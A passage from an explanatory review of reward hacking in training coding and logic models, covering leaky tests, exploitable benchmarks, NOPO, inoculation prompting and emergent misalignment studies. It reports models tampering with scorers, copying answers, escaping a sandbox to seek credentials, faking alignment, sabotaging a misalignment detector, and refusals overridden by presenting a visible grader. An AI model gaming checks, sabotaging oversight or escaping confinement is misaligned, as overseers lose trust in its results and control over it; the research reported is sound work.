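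A patch that differs from the reference may also be a valid alternative. The shares fall to 8.2 percent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 percent for Sonnet 5.5 when counting only differences on inputs mentioned in the issue. The sample covers only two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

These are the shares of tasks on which a determined attacker can succeed. The share of ordinary passing patches that are wrong is probably much smaller. Rajan also examined patches that developers had selected for passing their tests and then used to train an open coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. Of 873 that differed from the reference, a model reviewer classified 6.9 percent as wrong fixes. One loaded 400 components instead of the required 589. The estimate ranges from 6.4 to 10.5 percent depending on how two model reviews are combined, and no person labelled any of the cases. In a sample from a newer collection by Nvidia,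 the share was 2.3 percent.

Estimates from other methods are far higher. Rajan confirmed that 0.9 percent of passing patches from the leading models on a benchmark called DeepSWE were wrong, while TestJack, a tool that writes new tests for each passing patch, rejected 43.5 percent of the passing patches it examined on the same benchmark. The two studies looked at different models and attempts. Rajan's figure is a lower bound because it counted a patch as wrong only if it differed on a stated requirement and three model verdicts agreed. The gap is still too wide to give a reliable rate.

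### Adding tests can reject correct code

The obvious way to catch wrong code that passes its tests is to add more tests. SWE-bench needs them partly because it runs only the test files that the original developers changed, which may not cover everything a new patch affects (*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, 2025).

*SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests in two stages. It first writes tests for code that the patch affects but the existing tests never run. It then generates plausible but wrong patches that still pass, and writes tests to catch them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, about 20 percent.

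Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with added tests that depended on particular details of the reference patch. They revised or removed these tests because a correct patch written another way could have failed them.

*Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, gives an example of each kind of error. One task was to make a setting accept a text description in a second format. The tests also required patches to convert the text the same way as the reference patch, which the task hadn't specified, so they rejected three valid patches. In another task, a model had to remove a certain kind of code throughout a project but left five instances in a part the tests didn't check, so the incomplete patch passed.

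False rejections were common even in the field's standard benchmark. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI abandoned the benchmark, which it had curated itself. Its auditors selected 138 of the 500 tasks because models solved them inconsistently, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. According to Rajan, at least 59.4 percent of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required a specific implementation, and others checked for things not mentioned in the issue.

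That is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. The rate among the remaining 362 tasks is probably lower than 59.4 percent, because OpenAI chose to examine tasks that gave models trouble.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later had to withdraw that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the Pro tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes them as too strict, too vague or misleading. An earlier independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24 percent of the cases unsolvable, in part because some tests required class names that a solver could only guess.

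Running each new test on the reference patch catches some of these faults. Rajan found that among tests a language model wrote to block known wrong patches, 61.9 percent of the 105 that gave a clear result failed on the reference. But a test that accepts the reference may still reject other correct programs. The tests that OpenAI's reviewers objected to had also accepted the reference.

### Do better tests train a better policy?

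*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared weak and strong tests. Its main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks, once with about 3 tests per task and once with a separate set of about 105 per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, the model trained on the strong tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the difference. The study scored both models with the same kind of strong tests, which should have favoured the model trained on them, so the small difference is more surprising.

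Part of the explanation is that many of the supposed errors weren't errors. The study examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the weak tests but failed the strong ones, and confirmed that 47.57 percent were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The wrong programs also contained mistakes that the model had made before training. These programs' share of the reward didn't grow over 400 training steps, so the policy didn't seem to be learning to exploit gaps in the weak tests.

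This is reassuring only for small models and short training. A stronger policy might find errors that earn more reward, as larger policies did in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation. Some evidence also suggests that better tests help at larger scale. Rajan cites Arctic-SWE, a system whose developers strengthened the tests in three training sets and reported gains.

A more ambitious approach replaces tests with proofs. *SWE-Proof* (2026) provides a formal specification for every task in SWE-bench Verified, so that a program can check a proof that a patch meets it. Hidden tests missed about a quarter of the defects this verification caught. Agents solved more issues when they had a correct specification, but gained nothing when they had to write their own, because their specifications left out some of the behaviour the issue required. A proof covers only what the specification includes,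 so someone still has to work out what the user wanted.

### Learning only from failures

Another approach keeps the weak tests and changes what training learns from them. A program that gives a wrong output on one valid input is wrong, however well it does on others. A program that gives the right output on two inputs may still fail on a third. Xu and colleagues call a check one-sided when its rejections are reliable and its acceptances aren't, and describe it with two probabilities:

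$$q_{\text{neg}} = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{rejected}), \qquad q_{\text{pos}} = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}).$$

For the public contest tests, $q_{\text{neg}}$ is 100 percent because a program counts as correct only if it passes the full set, which includes the public tests. The $q_{\text{pos}}$ values are the 20.7, 24.0 and 64.5 percent in the first table.

Group-relative training, the standard method, treats acceptances and rejections as equally reliable. Xu and colleagues propose Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), which makes rejected programs less likely but does not directly reinforce accepted ones.

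For a rejected answer $y$ to question $x$, let

$$\Delta = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. $\Delta$ starts at zero and becomes negative as training makes the answer less likely. The loss on that answer is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta\Delta}\right).$$

Its slope, which determines how hard training pushes the answer's probability down, is $2/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the experiments, the slope is 1 at the start, 0.54 when $\Delta$ reaches −10 and 0.09 when it reaches −30. Training therefore pushes hard against mistakes the policy is still likely to make and only weakly against those it has mostly stopped making. Without this decrease, training could keep pushing on answers that hardly ever occur and destabilise the model.

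A second difficulty is that lowering one answer's probability must raise the probability of others, and a failed test gives no hint about which others would be better. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, pushing them down may only produce new failures. NOPO therefore multiplies the loss on each rejected answer by

$$\omega = \frac{c}{G},$$

where $c$ is the number of accepted answers in a group of $G$. If 4 of 16 programs pass, each of the 12 failures gets a weight of 0.25, for a total of 3. If 8 pass, the total is 4, the highest possible. If none pass, the weight is zero and training skips the group. Xu and colleagues' reasoning is that where some attempts survive the tests, the freed probability has a better chance of going to something useful.

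In the introduction's example of four programs, group-relative training reinforced the shortcut as strongly as the correct solution. NOPO would penalize each of the two faulty programs with a weight of 0.5 and would not directly reinforce or penalize the two that passed. The shortcut can still gain some of the probability that the faulty programs lose, and it counts towards the weight, so NOPO reduces the incentive for shortcuts without removing it. The two methods differ most when a shortcut is the only one of 16 programs to pass. Group-relative training then reinforces the shortcut very strongly, while NOPO only weakly penalizes the 15 failures.

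The measurements on CodeContests fit this account. After training with NOPO, the share of wrong programs among those that passed the public tests fell from 20.7 to 16.6 percent, whereas it rose after group-relative training.

### What NOPO gains, and at what price

Xu and colleagues evaluated the method mainly by pass@16, the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts is correct. Besides the three code collections, they used ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles with a program that checks only the form of the answer. They also used OlympiadBench, a set of mathematics and science problems on which the model searched its own solutions for errors.

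| Pass@16 | 4B, standard | 4B, NOPO | 8B, standard | 8B, NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 15.89 | 19.52 | 17.03 | 19.98 |
| CodeContests | 43.75 | 50.47 | 49.58 | 55.04 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.17 | 39.61 | 37.14 | 42.86 |
| ZebraLogic | 74.38 | 79.37 | 60.62 | 66.25 |
| OlympiadBench | 74.44 | 75.33 | 76.97 | 76.52 |
| Average | 48.93 | 52.86 | 48.27 | 52.13 |

On the code collections alone, the average gain is between 4 and 5 points for both models. The one loss is on OlympiadBench with the 8-billion-parameter model, which noticed only 8.8 percent of its wrong answers there. That left NOPO with few failures to learn from, and a method that learns from rejections needs a check that rejects a good share of the wrong answers. Nearly all the accepted ZebraLogic and TACO answers could be wrong without causing the same problem, because NOPO never reinforces accepted answers.

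Removing the group weight reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's gain over standard training from almost 4 points to about 1, with an average score of 49.35. A simpler alternative that gives accepted answers a tenth of the weight of rejected ones averaged 48.84 on that model and 50.69 on the smaller one.

Pass@16 conceals a large cost, however. The next table shows how the 4-billion-parameter model did on CodeContests with different numbers of attempts.

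| Attempts allowed | Before training | Standard training | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.04 | 37.23 | 26.87 |
| 4 | 33.51 | 40.74 | 40.58 |
| 16 | 41.18 | 43.75 | 50.47 |
| 512 | 51.05 | 48.54 | 66.95 |

Standard training produces much better first answers than NOPO, even though it reinforces wrong programs. On LiveCodeBench, standard training raised the first-answer score from 26.03 to 29.40, while NOPO lowered it slightly to 25.33. Standard training concentrates the policy on fewer solutions, which helps the first attempt but eventually limits what many attempts can find, while NOPO preserves the variety of solutions.

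That variety is useful only to someone who can find the correct program among the 16. Pass@16 assumes that a complete check can identify it, but Xu and colleagues designed the method for situations where no such check exists during training. A user who could run only the public tests would still be left with some wrong programs. NOPO therefore suits a developer who can run a thorough check at the end but not on every output during training.

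The main results also come from the same problems the models trained on. Training used only the public tests, so the models never saw the full verdicts, but the results are still weak evidence of how they would do on new problems. A separate experiment provides stronger evidence. After training on CodeContests, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 29.49 on three other code collections, compared with 23.30 after standard training and 23.66 before any training.

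Using NOPO on tasks like those in SWE-bench would be riskier. It relies on rejected answers being wrong, and OpenAI's audits show that this assumption often fails in real software projects. Each false rejection would make the model less likely to produce a correct patch, and no reward for other correct patches would offset this. Xu and colleagues did not test NOPO on such tasks, so a developer would first need to confirm that the tests accept correct solutions written in different ways.

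### Working code that maintainers refuse

Code can do everything the issue asks and still be unsuitable for a project because it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or makes later changes harder. Tests check what a program does, so they miss most of these problems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured this gap in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by asking the people who normally decide whether to merge code.

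Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues without being told who or what had written them. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and all but 31 had passed the tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch and gave their main reason for each rejection. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a 34 percent acceptance rate would give a score of 50 percent.

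After this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. On average across the five models, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. The unadjusted figures imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40 percent of the passing AI patches.

The maintainers rejected patches not only for poor quality but also for breaking other code or failing to fix the issue, so METR's gap includes wrong code that the tests missed. The merge rate hardly rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models.

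The models were at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human developer would. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches, and expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems. The review was also more lenient than usual because maintainers ignored the normal requirement to include tests. They couldn't run the project's automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human patches. The models are now old, and the evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores was weak.

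A smaller METR comparison in 2025 covered one model and 18 much harder tasks, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. The human-written solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the results aren't directly comparable.

In METR's 2026 study, maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. The difference from OpenAI's audit may reflect task selection, since OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for models and METR did not. METR's estimate is also very uncertain because it covers only 27 issues.

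This kind of review is hard to turn into a reward. Training can need millions of scored outputs, and METR's maintainers reviewed fewer than 350 patches. Their verdicts were also noisy, and they refused almost a third of the patches their own projects had accepted. Disagreement with those earlier decisions was smaller when the maintainers rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. They put about 85 percent of the human patches at least 80 percent of the way there. Such ratings would probably make a better training signal than yes-or-no verdicts.

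A model judge could review every patch, but it may not judge reliably. In Rajan's study, a model judged whether new tests would block known wrong patches. Running the code could check 61 of its "yes" answers, and 31 of those were right. This was a question about correctness, which a program could have answered better by running the test. A sensible design would let tests decide whether a patch can earn any reward and use the judge only to rank the patches that pass. The judge could then never reward code that fails, though a policy could still learn to write code that only looks well made.

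### Interference and exploitable tasks

A policy can also earn the reward without attempting the task, by changing how the tests run or by finding the answer in its environment. *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes this active exploitation from false acceptances that result from incomplete tests. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Adding tests wouldn't help here because the copied code is correct, so the developer has to remove the answer from the environment.

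Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents and see how widespread such weaknesses are. It solved none of the tasks, yet scored 100 percent on five benchmarks, about 100 percent on a sixth, about 98 percent on a seventh and 73 percent on the last. The researchers blame a failure to isolate the evaluator from the agent it evaluates. Because the agent was built to cheat, its scores don't show how often ordinary models cheat. But METR found in 2025 that some models interfered with their scoring in every attempt at certain tasks where they could see the scoring program.

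The first step is therefore to run the scoring program where the policy can't change it, and to keep the policy from reading the tests or the reference solution. Rajan's attacks on Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, give some support for hiding the tests. They succeeded on 2 of 62 tasks, and only when the attacker had read the scoring program.

Developers can also run an attacking agent on the tasks before training and remove or repair those it exploits. Rajan describes a project that did this with 1,968 command-line tasks and found that 323 were exploitable. In another project, one agent attacked the scoring programs and a second repaired them, which cut the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 from 69.9 to 12.1 percent. A less demanding screen uses no attacker. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that 16 ordinary attempts per task, scored with both weak and strong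 tests, were enough to flag the risky tasks. During training, 45.9 percent of the rewarded programs on flagged tasks were wrong or doubtful, compared with 2.1 percent on the others.

Deleting the exploitable tasks can leave mostly tasks that the policy never passes, and those give it no learning signal. In one of Rajan's runs with Sonnet 5.5, the attacker passed the tests on 32 of the 49 tasks, and 28 of those 32 were exploitable. Deleting the 28 would leave 21 tasks, only four of which the attacker had passed.

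Repairing exploitable tasks keeps them in use, but the repairs need careful checking. In one run, a model judge rated seven of eight exploitable tasks as fixed by new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one fix. Repairs by people can also leave tasks exploitable. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks for a second version. Rajan then attacked 100 of the tasks in that version, once with the tests visible and once with them hidden, and found 23 that still accepted a wrong patch. For each of the 23, he could add a test that the reference passed and the wrong patch failed. These tests block the exploits that the attacker found, but not any that it missed.

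## A model trained on tasks with known loopholes

Repairs miss some loopholes, so training will sometimes reward a shortcut. The model will then probably take that shortcut again. The damage is greater if the reward also changes the model's behavior on tasks unrelated to the loophole.

A 2025 experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues made this a serious concern. They trained a well-behaved model on examples of insecure code, and its behaviour got worse in general. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model advised a bored user to try random expired medicines and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others. Evans's model had learned by imitating examples, so the experiment left open whether rewarding shortcuts would have the same effect.

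### Hacking wherever there is a grader

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of the company's Claude model on the worst training environments they could find. Exame (2026) describes these as programming environments with known loopholes that could produce undeserved rewards. The researchers named the resulting model Hacker Opus.

Hacker Opus also hacked graded tasks outside its training, and Anthropic collected dozens of examples. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of an isolated environment and tried to obtain credentials. It also chose to hack in a test that imitated a real incident from July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that attack seemed aimed mainly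 at learning how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answer keys.

On tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, however, Hacker Opus behaved no worse than the regular model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape to the open internet when someone tried to persuade it to. Anthropic could overcome these refusals by telling the model that it would be graded and putting a grader in plain view.

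Whether the model behaved well therefore depended more on the presence of a grader than on the seriousness of the harm. This is reassuring about ordinary conversation but less so about agents, whose tasks often come with tests or scores. It also means anyone who can write the prompt can make a harmful request look like a graded task. Anthropic chose the environments because they were flawed, so the experiment doesn't show how much hacking results from ordinary training that includes a few bad tasks.

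### The wider spread in 2025

An earlier Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), found much broader damage. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. Some models received the hints in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a task, while others learned about the hacks beforehand from synthetic documents, such as invented articles and blog posts.

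The model learned to cheat and also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with fictional criminals and pretend to be aligned. In one case it reasoned privately that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, then told the user that it wanted to help people. When asked to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Further training with RLHF improved its behaviour in chat but left it misaligned in programming tasks.

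The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) used programming-contest problems with three built-in hacks and adapted Anthropic's six tests of misalignment. In the Frame Colleague test, the model works as a trading assistant and can fabricate a violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. In Monitor Disruption, it can use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would detect misalignment. The table shows some of the most misaligned models among those that received hints in the prompt, and all the models that learned to hack after training on documents.

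| Model and source of hints | Average of six tests | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

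The misalignment was more uneven than the averages suggest. In the worst run, Frame Colleague alone contributed almost 11 of the 12.8 points. Some of the rise may also have been unrelated to hacking, because a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model given the same training without loopholes also became slightly more misaligned. The researchers conclude that misalignment, unlike hacking, was inconsistent.

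Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and put hints about the hacks in the prompt. Misalignment rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. So the 2025 effect isn't unique to Claude or to Anthropic's training methods, but its size varies a lot between models and set-ups.

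### Why the two results might differ

The two Anthropic studies differed in several ways at once, so any explanation is tentative. One difference is that the 2025 study started from a pretrained model, while the 2026 study started from a version of Claude. If Claude's earlier training had given it a settled character, that character might have survived outside graded tasks.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether character training gives this kind of protection. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded hacks. The original model, given the same training without the constitution, went from hacking 3 percent of the time to 38 percent on new coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating. The models trained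 on the constitution also learned to hack, even when following the constitution still earned reward. But they hacked less than the original model on short writing tasks, which were unlike the coding tasks in training. This fits the pattern in Hacker Opus, where earlier training didn't stop the model from learning the shortcut but may have limited how far it spread.

Character training also made some of the misbehaviour harder to detect, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of the hacks by character-trained models. In a parallel experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers to requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The character-trained models preceded 92 percent of their harmful answers with reasoning that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this for 34 percent of its own.

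A second possible explanation is what the models were told about the hacks. Golechha and colleagues, who used Anthropic's prompts, note that the version with hints in the prompt explicitly asked the model not to use them. Rewarding a model for hacking under that prompt also rewards disobedience, which is a more general lesson. Astral Codex Ten makes a related suggestion about Hacker Opus. In Evans's work, a model could write insecure code for a user's cybersecurity class without becoming worse in general, so a model that sees hacking as part of passing its training may not come to see itself as a villain.

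Other writers think some kinds of behaviour spread more easily than others. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist distinguishes reflexes, such as a clickbait writing style, from plans that a model works out over many steps. He suspects that only reflexes carry over from graded tasks to ordinary use, since attacking a scorer is useful only when there is one. His evidence is mostly his own everyday use of models known for hacking benchmarks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, distinguishes automatic graders, which a model can hack, from graders that use looser rubrics, which it can only flatter or persuade. Astral Codex Ten interprets him as saying that models treat people like the second kind of grader. If so, reward training could still do harm in conversations where models don't hack, but the harm would look more like GPT-4o's sycophancy.

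The results may also be more similar than they first appear. After RLHF, the 2025 model behaved well in chat and badly in programming tasks, much as Hacker Opus behaved well until it encountered a grader. In both cases, an evaluation limited to conversation would have missed the problem.

### Permitting the shortcut during training

Even when developers can't find and close a loophole, they can try to limit what a model learns from exploiting it. The 2025 study did this by changing the training system prompt. According to The Decoder, prompts that strictly warned against hacking led to far more misalignment, while prompts that allowed it greatly reduced misalignment. Allowing hacking in the prompt is called inoculation prompting, and Anthropic says it already uses this method.

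In Jose and Stastny's version, the prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour here. The inoculated models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in their experiments. This is weak evidence against the method because, as they acknowledge, their low misalignment rates and wide error bars make the results hard to interpret.

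Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied the method in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples. They took pairs of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ containing a shortcut, and replaced $x$ with a prompt $x'$ that asked for the shortcut. They trained the model on the pairs $(x', y)$ and tested it with ordinary prompts. They hypothesize that the model learns to take the shortcut only when asked.

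A simplified case shows how this could work. Suppose the model takes the shortcut with probability $p$ and otherwise solves the problem honestly. Each training example of the shortcut strengthens the model's preference for it by an amount proportional to $1-p$. If $p$ is 0.1 under an ordinary prompt, this factor is 0.9. If the new instruction raises $p$ to 0.9, the factor is only 0.1, because the model already usually takes the shortcut.

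This predicts that instructions that make the untrained model take the shortcut more often should also inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues found this relationship in four of five cases, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, a version of Qwen2 7B that had not been trained to follow instructions, none of the instructions made the model take the shortcut before training, yet inoculation still worked, so a smaller push from training can't be the whole explanation. The model may also learn to associate the shortcut with the instruction, which is absent in ordinary use.

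In that fifth case, every training example was a program that hard-coded the answer to the visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still solved more problems correctly after training than before, presumably because it learned to write valid code from the examples without adopting the shortcut. Four unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come simply from changing the prompt.

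Small changes in wording can undo the effect. In an experiment on sycophancy, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond" that way. A developer would need to test each prompt and know which shortcut to permit.

### What permission leaves in place

The main objection is that an inoculated model still learns the bad behaviour. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained a model on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The model rarely showed broader misalignment under its default instructions, but prompts other than the inoculation prompt could still bring it out. The instruction "You are evil" did so easily, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. Even telling the model that it wrote secure code had some effect.

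Inoculation also leaves the reward unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a shortcut that passes the tests still reduces the credit that correct solutions receive, as in the introduction's example of four programs. Permission to use the shortcut can make this worse by leading the model to hack sooner. Wichers and colleagues propose generating the attempts under an ordinary prompt and adding the permission only when the model is trained on them, but they left testing this to future work.

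Jose and Stastny tried giving the permission in advance, so that it would carry over to later training that the developer doesn't control. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model came to describe hacking favourably and defended this view in debate. But after reward training on the exploitable tasks, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the others. The documents had already caused some misalignment in one test, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out.

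Documents may create a new association more easily than they override an existing one. In a control experiment, documents that linked hacking to particular ethical views did produce hacking models with those views. The model appeared to accept what it read in both experiments, so its stated opinions didn't predict how later training would change it.

### Hacking rates in released models

Released models differ widely in how often they hack rewards. Gray Swan (2026), which tests AI safety and security, launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker with a reward hacking benchmark on 1 December 2026. Fakti.bg reports hacking rates over 25 scenarios of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems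 less often* reports that the two companies' models took the first seven places. Gray Swan's own announcement gives a range of 0.7 to 9.5 percent for the best models and doesn't list GPT-6.2 Astra among them, so the exact ranking at the top is uncertain.

The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent probably reflects a real difference on these scenarios, but an average over 25 scenarios can hide a serious weakness. A model that hacked one scenario in a fifth of its attempts and never hacked the other 24 would also score 0.8 percent. We also can't tell from a low rate why a model rarely hacks. Its developer may have removed loopholes from training, inoculated the model or trained it on similar tests, and these would have different effects on unfamiliar tasks. Hacking rates also don't measure whether the behaviour has spread to deception or sabotage, which was the main concern of the 2025 study.

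Hacker Opus's behaviour also suggests that a test's result depends on how visible the scoring is. A test that hides its grader could miss hacking that appears when the model knows it is being scored, while a test with an obvious grader could exaggerate how much the model hacks in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no indication of the severe misalignment it later found when investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope.

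## Mathematics and logic rewarded for the final answer

A model has fewer ways to exploit the reward on a mathematics problem than in a software project. A program compares its final answer with a stored one, so there are no tests to edit and no project history to search. But a checker that compares only final answers is one-sided, like the public tests for contest programs. For example, striking out the two sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly reduces 13/34 to 1/4. The checker gives the first solution full reward and so reinforces the bad method.

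Training on many different problems weeds out methods that usually fail, but it keeps those that usually work, such as guessing a formula from the first few cases without proving it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often accept proofs with obvious flaws. Many theorems have no final answer to check, because the problem states the conclusion and the task is to prove it.

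### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a logic task in which the gap is easy to see. The model reads a description of some trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound. It has to write the shortest logical rule that picks out the eastbound trains, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The same rule can be written in many ways, so checkers usually run the model's rule on the labelled trains and compare its output with the labels.

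Suppose there are four trains. Train0 has a red car and a white one, train2 has a red car and a black one, and both go east. Train1 has a blue car, train3 has a green one, and both go west. The table compares three answers. Any train that an answer doesn't identify as eastbound counts as westbound.

| Answer | Labels right | Labels right after renaming | A new eastbound train with a red and a blue car |
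|---|---|---|---|
| Trains with a red car go east | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Right |
| Train0 and train2 go east | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | Wrong |
| Trains with a white or a black car go east | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Wrong |

A checker that looks only at the labels gives all three the same reward. Helff and colleagues separate the rule from the list with isomorphic perturbation testing. They give every train and car a new name, leave the colours and other attributes unchanged, and run the same answer again. The rule still works, but the list misses both eastbound trains because it uses their old names. The names have to be new because the list would still pass one time in six if the test only shuffled the four old names.

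Renaming the trains doesn't catch the answer about white and black cars, because that answer is also a list but describes each train instead of naming it. Testing the answer on new trains would expose it, and a length limit might too if there are many trains to describe.

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in four difficulty tiers, and each model answered each task once. A shortcut is an answer that passes with the original names but fails with the new ones. The last column is calculated from the study's figures.

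| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hardest 250 tasks: solved with a real rule | Hardest 250 tasks: passed if only labels count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% | 2% |

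On the hardest tasks, GPT-5 found a real rule half the time and GPT-5 nano only 3 percent of the time, yet a checker that verified only the labels would rank GPT-5 nano well above GPT-5.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. Eight other models, including GPT-4o and three sizes of Ministral, took none. But the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and GPT-5 nano alone accounts for almost three-quarters of the shortcuts, which weakens the comparison. Two OLMo-3 models known to have had this training also took none. The most useful comparison is between OLMo-3 32B, which took no shortcuts, and OLMo-3.1 32B, which took 13 after a longer period of reward training with the same set-up.

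Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a training experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the label-only checker and one with a checker that renamed everything first. With the label-only checker, the label score and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. The label score then kept climbing while the other levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covered only one small model and one kind of puzzle, but it shows that the checker alone can cause the behaviour.

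GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts when given more thinking time, and Helff and colleagues infer that extra computation may go into exploiting the checker. But more thinking time also raised the share of the hardest tasks that the model actually solved from 8 to 44 percent. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote its list as a rule that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars identified by name. The researchers suggest that training may have encouraged concealment, but the task asks for a rule, so the model may simply have been following the required format. They had no access to the model's reasoning and can't tell from its outputs which explanation is right.

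Renaming takes very little effort and spares the evaluator from judging any reasoning. It works because the answer is a rule, which a program can run again on an altered task. When a solution ends in a number, such as 1/4, or consists of a written proof, the evaluator has to look at the steps because a program can't rerun the answer.

### Scoring the steps

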